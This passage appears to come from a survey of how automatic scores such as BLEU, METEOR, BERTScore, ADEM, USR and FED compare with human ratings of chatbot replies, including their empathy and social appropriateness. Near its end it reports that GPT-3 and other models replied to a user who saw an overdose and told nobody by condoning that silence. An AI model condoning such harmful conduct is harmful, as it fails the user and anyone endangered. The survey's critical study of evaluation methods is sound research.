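The most direct fix is to collect more references. BLEU already allows several references, since translators often produce several versions of a sentence. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, tried this on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations. For each of 6,740 contexts, they had a crowd worker write four more replies. They scored each response against each of the five references and kept the highest score.

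In one of their examples, a diner asks for the bill and the system responds that it will grab the bill and be right back. The original reference is a question about how everything was, so BLEU-2 is 0.03. One of the new references is "i'll be right back with it", and BLEU-2 rises to 0.33.

Results for whole systems show how misleading a single reference can be. Gupta and colleagues treated human replies as the output of another system and compared them with replies from four models, three generative and one retrieval-based.

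| Source of the replies | BLEU-2, one reference | BLEU-2, several | ROUGE-L, one reference | ROUGE-L, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.051 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.350 |
| Best model on that score | 0.066 | 0.106 | 0.209 | 0.304 |

All three generative models beat the people on both scores when there was one reference, but the people scored clearly higher when there were several. Part of their lead may come from individual style, because the same worker wrote all four new replies to a context, and one of these replies served as the human entry. Still, the single-reference ranking was plainly wrong, and the extra references corrected it.

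Agreement with human ratings rose quickly up to three to five reference replies and levelled off at about eight, so a modest number seems to be enough. Gupta and colleagues suggest collecting more for open questions such as "What did you do yesterday?" than for "Would you like to dance?", which has fewer possible answers.

Adding references can raise the scores of good responses that had matched none of the existing ones, but it doesn't lower the scores of bad responses. Adding "Oh no losing a dog hurts so much" to the references for the dead dog example raises the warm response's BLEU-2 from 0 to 0.46, while the cruel response keeps its 0.70. When a response's score is the highest it gets against any reference, an extra reference can never lower it. Gupta and colleagues note that the scores of dull responses rise as well. Extra references taken from social media may also include more rude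 replies for a response to match.

Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *ΔBLEU*, found a way to make some matches count against a response. They started with Twitter exchanges that crowd workers had rated highly and searched 29 million others for similar ones, taking up to 15 further replies for each. Five workers then rated each reply, and the researchers converted the ratings to weights from −1 to +1. They kept the bad replies in the set. ΔBLEU changes only the precision in the BLEU formula:

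p_n = sum of (matches × highest weight of any reference containing the n-gram) / sum of (count in the response × highest weight of any reference)

Both sums run over the n-grams in the responses. If every weight is 1, the result is ordinary BLEU.

Suppose the original reference reply about the dead dog has a weight of +1, and the cruel sentence is added to the reference set with a weight of −1. The seven shared words still score +1 each, because the formula uses the highest weight. "Glad" and "funny" occur only in the bad reference, so they score −1 each, and unigram precision falls from 7/9 to 5/9. Five of the eight bigrams score +1 and three score −1, so bigram precision falls from 5/8 to 2/8. The cruel response's ΔBLEU-2 is 0.37, about half its earlier score of 0.70. This is an improvement, but the score is still higher than the warm response's zero, and the reduction depends on somebody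 having foreseen the insult or found it in a corpus.

The weights would also have to measure social appropriateness, but the workers in this study judged relevance, so the replies with strongly negative weights were mostly off topic. An innocent remark about the weather in Russia got −0.7, while a retort telling someone that their imagination was "very wrong" got only −0.1. If raters judged manners instead, ΔBLEU would penalise matches with rude references, at least where the wording doesn't also occur in a polite one. Galley and colleagues describe their method as moving part of the human evaluation into the score, where developers can use it repeatedly. The knowledge of what is acceptable would still come from people, in this case the raters, as it does when perplexity is measured on a hand-picked corpus.

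### Synonyms and word vectors

Another group of repairs loosens the definition of a match. METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie designed for translation, pairs up the words of the two texts in stages. It looks for identical words, then for words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers") and then for synonyms. It calculates precision and recall from these pairs and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

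F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

It then groups the matched words into as few unbroken *chunks* as possible and applies a penalty for scattered matches:

METEOR = F × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³)

The score does not use a geometric mean of n-gram precisions, so a response can score above zero without sharing any long phrase with the reference. In the dog example, "that must be very difficult" would now match the reference in full. But the cruel response scores 0.77 because it has seven matched words in two chunks ("I am so" and "that must be very"). "I am sorry to hear that" scores 0.36, and the warm response still scores 0 because none of its words is a synonym of a word in the reference.

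METEOR's emphasis on recall also suits translation better than conversation, because a translation should cover the source's content, but a comforting reply doesn't have to include everything in another comforting reply. A later version of METEOR by Denkowski and Lavie (2011) distinguishes content words from function words, which partly addresses the complaint that "so" counts as much as "sorry".

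Embedding scores go further. An *embedding* represents a word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed, takes its vectors from BERT, a neural network that gives the same word different vectors in different sentences. For each token in the reference, one finds the most similar token in the response, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

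Recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest cosine with any token in the response

Precision = the same average over the response's tokens, compared with the reference

BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both give "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore is meant to correct such errors. It can also give rare words more weight than common ones, using the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain each word. This weighting clearly helped with image captions but made little consistent difference in translation.

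It is less clear how well BERTScore handles small changes that reverse the meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested it on sentence pairs that differ mainly in word order, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of paraphrases from non-paraphrases, BLEU reached 0.53 and BERTScore reached 0.69, which is still far from reliable. They did not test BERTScore on dialogue or on pairs like "sorry" and "glad".

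BERTScore may rank such pairs wrongly. If the seven shared words in the cruel response have nearly the same vectors as in the reference, its unweighted BERTScore would be about 0.78 even if "glad" and "funny" resembled no word in the reference. They probably resemble "sorry" and "hard" somewhat, since people use them in the same positions, and this would raise the score further. The warm response shares no words with the reference, so it would need an average similarity above 0.78 to score higher.

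Simpler embedding scores, which use one fixed vector per word, can rate an inappropriate response highly, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. A Twitter user said they had never felt sadder. The reference reply was an offer to listen that ended with "youre welcome", while the proposed response was "i'm just so happy for you". Human raters gave the response a low rating, but its embedding scores were high. The researchers suspected that the high scores came from the common word "i" and the closeness of "happy" and "welcome". They suggest that such scores mostly measure whether a response is on the same topic as the reference.

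Combining embeddings with several references doesn't fully solve the problem either. Gupta and colleagues write that human replies consistently ranked first once they used several references, but in their own results a basic neural model still scored slightly higher than people on two of the embedding scores.

Zhang and colleagues state the goal as semantic equivalence between the response and the reference. Even a perfect measure of this would be limited in conversation, because replies with opposite meanings can both be polite, as when one friend agrees to see a film and another would rather do something active.

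The table shows how far each repair addresses each fault.

| Fault | Several references | ΔBLEU | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses share no words with the reference | Largely, if the references are varied | Largely, if the references are varied | Only for synonyms and word forms | For paraphrases, but not for different good answers |
| One word reverses the meaning | No | Only if a badly rated reference contains the word | No | Uncertain |
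| Context is not an input | No | Only through the ratings of the references | No | No |
| Every word counts alike | No | No | Partly, in the later version | Partly, with optional weighting |
| The reference is rude | No | Yes, if raters judge manners | No | No |

Which system ranks highest also depends on which score the developer chooses. Khayrallah and colleagues trained 1,750 chatbots and ranked them, along with six publicly available models, by a range of automatic scores. On one test set, 48% of the systems were in the top tenth on at least one score. If the scores had agreed perfectly, the figure would have been 10%.

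### Tasks with few valid outputs

Counting shared words works best when the task largely determines what a good output contains, as it does in translation. Zhang and colleagues report a system-level correlation of 0.97 between BLEU and human judgement for 16 systems that translated German into English in 2018. An image caption is less constrained, because the picture doesn't determine which details to mention. For 12 captioning systems, with about five references per image, the correlation was −0.02 for BLEU and 0.09 for ROUGE-L. Chat is usually even less constrained, because the subject can change from one turn to the next.

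The high correlations for translation also come from scores averaged over whole systems. Banerjee and Lavie report a correlation of 0.96 for METEOR across seven systems translating from Chinese, but only 0.33 for individual sentences.

Some parts of dialogue resemble translation. In a booking or information service, one component may decide what to tell the user and another may put it into words. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to work better for the second component, though they noted that this needed testing.

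In such a narrow task, overlap might even help to detect rudeness. Suppose the component has to tell the user when the library closes, and the only reference is "The library closes at eight". The response "The library closes at eight, genius" has a BLEU-2 of 0.82, while the polite "It closes at eight" gets 0.55. If the polite version is added to the references, it scores 1 and the sarcastic one stays at 0.82, so the polite response ranks higher. A few references could cover most polite ways to give a closing time, but not most kind ways to respond to a death.

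## How overlap scores compare with human ratings of general quality

A score with obvious faults can still be useful if the cases that expose them are rare. To test this for BLEU and ROUGE, researchers collect responses from dialogue systems, have people rate them and calculate how closely the scores follow the ratings. In almost all of these tests, people have rated general quality rather than social appropriateness.

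### The 2016 test and its correction

Liu and colleagues published the best-known test in 2016. They kept ratings from 23 volunteers, all from a university computer science department. The volunteers rated responses from 1 to 5 for 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from technical conversations about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Each context had five responses: a random line from the test set, two that retrieval systems had picked, one that a neural network had generated and one that a person had written.

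On Twitter, BLEU-2 had the highest correlation with human ratings of any overlap score, a Spearman correlation of 0.36. If scores and ratings both followed a bell curve, BLEU-2 would put about 62% of random pairs of responses in the same order as the raters did, compared with 50% for guessing. On Ubuntu, no score correlated significantly with the ratings. Disagreement among the volunteers can't explain this, because when Liu and colleagues randomly split them into two groups, the groups' average ratings had a correlation of about 0.95.

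Even the modest correlation on Twitter was largely due to formatting. Every message in the data began with a marker that identified the speaker, and these markers helped create matching word pairs between responses and references that had little else in common. A year later, several of the same researchers removed the markers and repeated the calculation. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) reports in an appendix that the correlation for BLEU-2 fell to 0.07 and that none of the recalculated overlap scores was still significant.

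| Spearman correlation with ratings | Twitter, as published | Twitter, without markers | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | not reported | 0.06 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | not reported | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | not applicable | 0.96 |

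These figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 responses. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.52 for the published 0.36, and from −0.13 to 0.26 for the corrected 0.07. Lowe and colleagues also collected a larger set of 4,104 responses to Twitter contexts, rated by crowd workers. In that set, the correlation with human ratings was 0.04 for BLEU-2, 0.05 for BLEU-4 and 0.06 for ROUGE-L. Each response had only one rating, and noise in single ratings lowers every correlation. But if the raters' median kappa of 0.63 is a fair guide to their reliability, correcting for this noise would raise the figure for BLEU-2 only from 0.04 to 0.05.

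The main problem was that good responses got low scores. In one analysis, Lowe and colleagues rescaled BLEU-2 and ROUGE to the five-point scale used for the human ratings. Of the 237 responses that people had rated 4 or 5, 147 scored 2 or lower on both metrics.

### What the ratings measured

The volunteers in the 2016 study rated whether a response was sensible. Lowe and colleagues have some evidence on how crowd workers understand such a question. In pilot surveys, they asked workers how appropriate each response was overall and, separately, how on-topic it was. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.72, and workers often gave the same number for both. They then dropped the topic question and asked only for overall quality.

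They also filtered the replies people wrote for the study for potentially offensive language before anyone rated them. This is a reasonable way to treat crowd workers, but it removes some of the responses that would show whether a score detects rudeness.

The 2016 study comes closest to testing social appropriateness with the reply "i'm just so happy for you" to the sad Twitter user. The volunteers rated it low, but its BLEU-1 and embedding scores were far too high. Its BLEU-2 score was close to zero, but so was the score for "makes sense. thanks!", a reply to someone explaining how many people a stadium holds, which people rated highly. BLEU-2 therefore didn't separate the bad reply from the good one. The low human rating of the "happy" reply is also hard to interpret, because the volunteers may have found it unkind or simply thought that it made no sense.

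The studies remove the main argument for using overlap scores as a stand-in for human judgments of social appropriateness, which was that the scores at least track how good people think a response is. Weak correlations with ratings of whether a response makes sense don't prove that the scores also fail to measure appropriateness.

### ADEM: learning to predict the ratings

Lowe and colleagues had collected their ratings to train a replacement. Their score, ADEM, starts with a neural network that has learned to predict the next message in Twitter conversations. The network turns the context, the reference and the response into vectors c, r and x, which the researchers then shorten to 50 numbers each. ADEM combines them:

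score = (c·Mx + r·Nx − α) / β

The dots stand for dot products, which are large when two vectors point in similar directions. M and N are matrices, grids of numbers that training adjusts to bring the scores as close as possible to the human ratings. The constants α and β put the initial scores on a scale from 1 to 5. A response therefore scores well if, after these adjustments, it resembles the reference, fits the context, or does both.

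On 616 responses not used in training, ADEM's correlation with the ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2 and 0.10 for ROUGE. It did worse on systems absent from its training data. Lowe and colleagues trained it four times, each time leaving out all the responses from one source, and tested it on that source alone. The correlations averaged 0.15, with 0.03 for one retrieval system. Some decline was predictable, because a test on a single source doesn't measure whether ADEM can tell good sources from bad. But developers mostly need to score new systems, often in versions that differ only slightly.

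In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) found more basic problems with ADEM. Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average received a mean ADEM score of 2.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.34. Reversing the word order left the mean at 2.75, and repeating the context as the response raised it to 3.03. The stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the real reply in 87% of conversations.

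In one of their examples, a Twitter user says they are getting over a cold. A reply hoping that it clears up soon got 5 from human raters and 2.9 from ADEM. An offer of an autographed copy of something got 1 from the raters and 3.9 from ADEM. The researchers found replies like this offer by searching a database of customer service tweets for the ones with the highest ADEM scores. People gave 250 of these replies an average of 1.9.

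Sai and colleagues trace the problem to ADEM's formula. Once the context and reference are fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the response's vector, x. A good response whose vector lies between those of two bad ones therefore can't outscore both. Lowe and colleagues had already noticed that ADEM avoided extreme scores. They blamed the training method, which penalises large errors so heavily that predicting a score near the average is safer. Both explanations may be right.

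Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM on ratings of overall quality, so even a perfect version would have predicted only those ratings. The same design could be trained on ratings of politeness. They found that ADEM reached a correlation of 0.4 with half of its training data, so about a thousand politeness ratings might be enough, but the new metric might be just as easy to fool.

### USR and FED: scores without a reference

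Later researchers tried to do without both references and training on ratings. For USR, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, began with RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words from the words on both sides, and trained it further on the kind of conversation they wanted to score. USR then combines two types of measurement:

- **Predicting words.** The model hides each word of the response in turn and estimates the probability of the hidden word. The result is meant to show whether the response is understandable and natural. It resembles perplexity, except that the model also sees the words that come after the hidden one.
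- **Recognising the real reply.** A version of the model learns to tell the reply that a person gave in a conversation from a random one. Its estimate of the probability that a response is the real reply shows whether the response fits the context, is interesting and uses a fact or character description that the speaker was given.

A regression then weights these measurements to predict overall quality. Six dialogue researchers had rated responses on the same five qualities and on overall quality. On Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about interesting facts, USR's correlation with their overall ratings was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for BLEU-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L. On PersonaChat, where people play characters, the correlations were 0.47, 0.11 and 0.07. Mehri and Eskenazi also showed that overlap is easy to exploit by building a single "response" from the ten most common tokens in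 Topical-Chat, mostly words such as "the" and "that". When given as the reply every time, it scored 3.6 points higher than a trained dialogue model on F1, a measure of shared words that balances precision and recall.

None of the five qualities concerns manners. Mehri and Eskenazi argue that the list is thorough because a regression on the five human ratings predicts the overall rating with a correlation of 0.97. However, they told raters to give an overall impression "given your answers above". Raters who followed this instruction would have based their overall rating on those five qualities, whatever they thought of a response's tone.

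The training task has a similar gap. If someone on the internet answered "I burned the dinner again" with an insult, the model learns to rank that insult above a random line about the weather, because the insult was the real reply.

The other score, FED, comes closer to social quality. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, used DialoGPT, a model trained to predict replies in 147 million Reddit exchanges, as a stand-in for the user. FED measures how likely the model is to react to a response with praise or with a complaint:

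score = sum of log-probabilities of the positive reactions − sum of log-probabilities of the negative ones

The researchers wrote sets of reactions for 18 qualities, eight of single responses and ten of whole conversations. The reactions for how interesting a response is, for example, include "Wow! Very interesting" and "That's really boring". The researchers tested these sets on 124 conversations people had with Meena, with the chatbot Mitsuku or with another person.

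FED's correlation with the overall rating was at best 0.21 for single responses and 0.44 for whole conversations. One of the 18 questions was whether the system had a likeable personality. Likeability is closer to appropriate conduct than relevance or fluency is, though it is not the same thing. In a regression that predicted people's overall impression of a conversation, likeability had the largest weight of the ten qualities, though only by a small margin, so social impressions seem to be part of general quality when people judge a whole conversation. Raters agreed well about likeability, with a correlation of 0.84 between individual ratings and the average. FED's correlation with likeability was between 0.05 and 0.26, depending on the version of DialoGPT.

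Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that their method could extend to other qualities. A developer could try "That was rude" as a negative reaction. This would probably work only to the extent that Reddit users object to rudeness, and people often ignore it or are rude in return.

### Twenty-three scores on ten collections

By 2021 there were many new scores, most of them tested on different data. To compare them, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) ran 23 scores on ten collections of rated responses in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*. They left out perplexity because they had no access to the models that generated the responses. The overlap scores could be computed on the six collections that included references. The table gives response-level Spearman correlations with the ratings.

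| Conversations | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | ADEM | USR | FED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.39 | −0.06 | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| PersonaChat | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| ConvAI2 (based on PersonaChat) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| DailyDialog (everyday English) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| EmpatheticDialogues (emotional situations) | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
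| Twitter | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 |

The overlap scores did better than the 2016 study suggests. On Twitter, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L beat USR. Yeh and colleagues think this is because the responses in some collections came from simple systems, which often generate irrelevant words that overlap scores can detect. The same scores did worse on ConvAI2, DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues, where the systems were stronger. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit PersonaChat, where the responses also came from simple systems and only METEOR did reasonably well.

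If overlap scores mainly detect irrelevant words, they become less useful as systems improve, because fluent modern chatbots rarely generate such words.

ADEM's correlation was near zero on five of the six collections. Most of the newer scores did best on the data their designers had used, and USR's correlation dropped from 0.42 on Topical-Chat to 0.06 on DailyDialog. Averaging all the scores gave surprisingly good results on most collections, which suggests that the scores make somewhat different errors, but an average can't measure a quality that none of them measures.

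### Ranking whole systems

One defence of BLEU is that its designers meant it to score whole test sets, not single responses. Chance matches and misses partly cancel out over thousands of replies, and developers often want to know only which system is better. In translation, BLEU's designers reported a correlation of 0.99 between systems' BLEU scores and human judgement, though they compared only five systems.

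In *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2020) trained ten dialogue systems on film and television subtitles and had five people rate each system's responses to 56 contexts. They then ranked the systems by these ratings and by automatic scores. The Spearman correlation with the human ranking was −0.36 for BLEU-1, 0.09 for BLEU-2, 0.07 for METEOR and 0.35 for ROUGE-L. Rankings from two halves of the human ratings correlated at 0.87, which is a practical ceiling for any score.

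Sato and colleagues also proposed an alternative test in which a system scores four candidate replies to a context instead of generating its own. The test counts how often the system assigns the highest probability to the right reply. In ordinary tests of this kind, the three wrong candidates are random lines, which may be very easy to rule out or may happen to be acceptable. They instead searched for lines that shared content words with the right reply and had five people remove the acceptable ones. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking. With random wrong candidates, the average correlation was 0.43, but individual results ranged from 0.06 to 0.67 depending on which lines were drawn.

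None of the automatic scores had a statistically significant correlation. With ten systems, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this study can't show that selection beats ROUGE-L or that ROUGE-L is useless. Much of this literature also compares too few systems. Lowe and colleagues had reported a system-level correlation of 0.95 for ADEM and 0.31 for BLEU-2 across four systems, where a Pearson correlation has to reach 0.95 to be significant. Two of the collections in the comparison of 23 scores contained only two systems, so every correlation was either 1 or −1, and METEOR had 1 in one collection and −1 in the other.

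The largest system-level test of overlap scores in that comparison covered 11 systems on Twitter. METEOR had a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with human ratings but a Spearman correlation of 0.08, which can happen when one or two extreme systems produce most of the apparent relationship. The corresponding figures were 0.49 and 0.22 for ROUGE-L, and −0.06 and 0.05 for BLEU-4. On Topical-Chat, METEOR had a Pearson correlation of 0.94, almost as strong as the correlation between perplexity and human ratings for versions of Meena, but that test covered only five systems. The evidence against overlap scores is therefore weaker for whole systems than for single responses, but their best results come from very small groups of systems and did not hold in the larger Twitter test.

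Selection tests could in principle measure conduct if the wrong candidates were relevant but rude, because a system could then do well only by giving the polite reply a higher probability. People would have to write or choose those candidates, and the test would still measure the system's probabilities, not the replies it gives users.

### Tests since 2025

The studies discussed so far concern systems that are now obsolete. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the strongest recent defence of BLEU, tested it on replies by large language models. The data came from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' replies to the same request and choose the better one. Other language models wrote the references, and the study counted how often users had preferred the reply with the higher BLEU score.

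| Method | Agreement with users' choices |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the longer reply | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a weak model | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from a strong model | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

A *reward model* is a network trained on human preferences to score replies. The paper also gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. With 889 pairs of replies, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so BLEU with good references was roughly as accurate as reward models.

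Chang and colleagues then used BLEU to train models, having them generate several replies to each request and rewarding those that overlapped more with the reference. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the average score on four tests of following instructions rose from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with a reward model raised it to 45.9, and training with random rewards raised it only to 35.3. Human evaluators found the models trained with BLEU about as good as those trained with a reward model.

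These results indicate that BLEU can be useful for open-ended text. They probably differ from the earlier ones because the replies are long and the references are excellent. One request in the paper is for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reply with the right figure scores 0.18 because it shares "6.1" and the language headings with the reference, while a reply with wrong figures scores 0.10. Chang and colleagues conclude that BLEU rewards correct facts and proper formatting. These matter less in a short reply to news of a death, which has few facts to get right and needs no headings.

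The study also offers little evidence about whether replies were socially appropriate. Users chose the reply they preferred overall, and nobody rated appropriateness separately. Because some reference models refused certain requests on safety grounds, the researchers kept only requests that every reference model had answered properly. This removed 11 of 900 requests, too few to change the percentages, but such requests are among those where responding appropriately to harmful content matters most. If training with BLEU did make a model more polite, the politeness probably came from the wording of the assistants that wrote the references.

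Other recent results are less favourable to overlap scores. On three collections of open-ended dialogue, *DRE* (2025) reports correlations with human ratings below 0.4 for BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, and above 0.6 for most scores that rely on large language models. *BALSAM* (2025), which presents a set of tests for language models in Arabic, reports very poor correlations for BLEU and ROUGE, though most of its tasks are not conversation. Arabic words often change form, which makes exact matches rarer. Using a language model to extract the answer from a longer reply generally raised the correlations, so part of the problem was the extra text around the answer.

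Developers of chatbots still report overlap scores. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) re-examined LAPDOG, a 2023 system that plays a character and looks up short stories to enrich that character. Its developers had used overlap with a single human reply both to train it and to show that it had improved. Zhang and Traum retrained the system and collected ratings from two people and two language models on 20 dialogues. The people and the models largely agreed with one another but not with the overlap scores. The sample was very small, and one of the two people was Traum, although the responses were anonymous and in random order.

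Zhang and Traum also found that LAPDOG's software had deleted some turns from the conversations and assigned others to the wrong speaker, so even the human reference could be an incoherent answer to what remained. One conversation kept the line "A little bit. I can get into Taylor Swift" but lost the question about country music that it answered. When they repeated the original experiment on this damaged data, LAPDOG still scored higher than the system without stories, with a ROUGE-L of 15.8 against 15.2. Overlap scores don't use the context, so they could not show that the context had become nonsense.

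## Tests on empathy, emotional support and prosocial replies

Few studies compare BLEU, ROUGE or perplexity with human ratings of social quality. Only one of the studies below was designed to measure how closely BLEU and ROUGE scores match human ratings of emotional support. Most of the others report automatic scores and human ratings for the same systems in separate tables. Readers can compare the two rankings, but the researchers were mainly trying to show that a new dataset or system worked.

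### Ranking seven systems on emotional support

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FEEL*, compared seven systems that talk to people in distress, three of them older models built for this purpose and four general-purpose large language models. Each system handled ten topics, and the researchers kept the replies to similar lengths. For every pair of systems, people chose the better one or declared a tie on five aspects: fluency, identifying the problem, empathy, suggestions and security. The wins and losses gave a human ranking of the systems for each topic.

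The researchers then ranked the systems by each automatic score and compared each ranking with the human one. The last column below shows the average number of places between a system's two ranks.

| Score | Average Spearman correlation | Average error in places |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | −0.14 | 2.40 |
| BLEU-2 | −0.08 | 2.34 |
| ROUGE-1 | −0.26 | 2.71 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.33 | 2.74 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.20 | 2.54 |
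| METEOR | −0.03 | 2.40 |
| FEEL | 0.40 | 1.66 |
| Random order | 0 | 2.29 |

All six overlap scores did slightly worse than putting the systems in random order. FEEL, the researchers' own measure, combines the judgements of three large language models and did clearly better. Its correlation of 0.40 is still modest, but people don't agree closely on such matters either. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives 0.3 to 0.5 as the typical correlation between two people's ratings of subjective qualities in a conversation.

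The evidence that the correlations are negative is weaker than the evidence that they are not positive. If the ten topics were independent tests and there were no real relationship, the average correlation would fall between about −0.25 and 0.25 in 95% of such studies. The averages for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 fall outside that range. But the same seven systems appear in every topic, so the tests are not independent and the true range is wider.

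One possible reason for a negative correlation is that some of the systems had learned from the references. *Before and After ChatGPT*, a review of emotional-support systems by Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), lists the papers behind all three older models among those that use ESConv, a collection of conversations between people with a problem and crowd workers trained to support them. If the references also came from ESConv, the older models would have learned to write in the same style. A large language model might give better support but share fewer words with the reference.

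This explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues don't say where their references came from or publish results for each system. It also can't fully account for the results. If a score had ranked all three older models above all four language models, and people had ranked all four language models above the older ones, the correlation would have averaged about −0.75. The lowest correlation was −0.33, so any reversal was partial.

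The human ranking also mixes social quality with other things, such as fluency, which was one of the five aspects and which large language models probably did well on. Zhang and colleagues don't rank the systems separately on empathy or say how many people did the judging. Their result is good evidence against using overlap to choose between systems for emotional support, at least when the systems are as different as these, but it doesn't show how well overlap tracks empathy alone.

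### Empathy ratings beside BLEU and perplexity

In an older study, *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) did ask about empathy separately. They worried that models trained on internet conversations might pick up the callousness found there. They had 810 US crowd workers hold about 25,000 short conversations, known as EmpatheticDialogues. In each, one worker described a situation in which they had felt a given emotion, such as pride or loneliness, and the other responded without seeing the emotion's name.

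The researchers tested generative systems, which write their own replies, and retrieval systems, which pick one from a stock of human replies. They first trained all the systems on Reddit conversations, then trained some further on EmpatheticDialogues. Some of those also received a label with the likely emotion or topic of the message. Crowd workers gave each system at least 100 ratings from 1 to 5. They rated empathy by whether the responses showed understanding of the speaker's feelings. The relevance rating covered whether the responses seemed appropriate and on topic, so "appropriate" again meant sensible.

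The table shows the generative systems and the BERT-based retrieval systems. BLEU here is the average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 on a scale from 0 to 100, calculated against one human reply.

| System | Perplexity | BLEU | Empathy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Reddit only | 27.96 | 5.01 | 2.31 | 2.21 |
| Generative, further training | 21.24 | 6.27 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Generative, with emotion label | 24.30 | 4.36 | 3.16 | 3.19 |
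| Generative, with topic label | 25.40 | 4.17 | 3.09 | 3.12 |
| Retrieval, Reddit training and replies | – | 4.26 | 3.06 | 3.29 |
| Retrieval, Reddit training, empathetic replies | – | 5.97 | 3.43 | 3.49 |
| Retrieval, further training | – | 6.21 | 3.71 | 3.76 |
| Retrieval, with emotion label | – | 6.20 | 3.93 | 3.96 |
| Retrieval, with topic label | – | 6.18 | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| People | – | – | 4.19 | 4.55 |

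The four generative systems rank in the same order on perplexity as on empathy ratings. Such a match would happen by chance only once in 24 tries, but the top three systems are within 0.16 of one another on empathy, which is about the margin of error. The Reddit-only system clearly had the lowest empathy rating, and it also had the worst perplexity. This makes sense, because the researchers measured perplexity on replies by people they had asked to be empathetic.

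The Reddit-only system ranked second by BLEU, above two systems that people rated about 0.8 points higher for empathy. Among the retrieval systems, the two without further training ranked lowest on both BLEU and empathy, but the order of the top three by BLEU was the reverse of their order by empathy. Those three have almost identical BLEU scores, while their empathy ratings range from 3.71 to 4.03.

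In one of the study's examples, a speaker said that someone had come to their door with a gun, and the generative system with the topic label replied, "I'm glad to hear that." If the reference had been "I'm sorry to hear that", this inappropriate response would have had a BLEU-2 of 0.63 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

BLEU looks better in a comparison of all the systems. Across the fourteen that have both a BLEU score and human ratings, including five smaller retrieval systems that the table leaves out, the Spearman correlation between BLEU and empathy is 0.68. That is too high to dismiss as chance, although the systems are closely related. This is the strongest evidence for BLEU as a measure of social quality. Some systems still ranked very differently on the two measures. The generative system with further training, for example, ranked first on BLEU but only ninth for empathy.

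However, the same figures give a correlation of 0.72 between BLEU and relevance, and of 0.97 between relevance and empathy. The systems that stayed on topic were also the ones that people found empathetic, so BLEU could have correlated with the empathy ratings only because it correlated with relevance. Testing this would require systems that all stay on topic but differ in warmth. In 2018, the weaker systems often failed to make sense, and it's hard for an off-topic reply to show understanding. Modern systems rarely fail in this way, so relevance is probably a much poorer guide to their empathy.

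Some evidence also supports scores that compare meaning instead of exact words. In *ER-EDF* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, annotators chose the more "empathetically appropriate" response in each pair. Two measures based on BERTScore matched their choices on about 75% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The better measure matched on 82% of pairs from one collection of conversations and 69% from the other.

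But the correlation between the size of this measure's preference and people's choices was only 0.25. Both figures could be right if the annotators and the measure both favored the same system in most comparisons. The measure would then match people's choices most of the time, even if it were poor at identifying the cases where they preferred the other system.

### Replies to harmful remarks

When a user says something harmful, a reply needs more than empathy. *PROSOCIALDIALOG* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who saw someone overdose and told nobody. Replies from three well-known models of the time, including GPT-3, condoned the user's silence.

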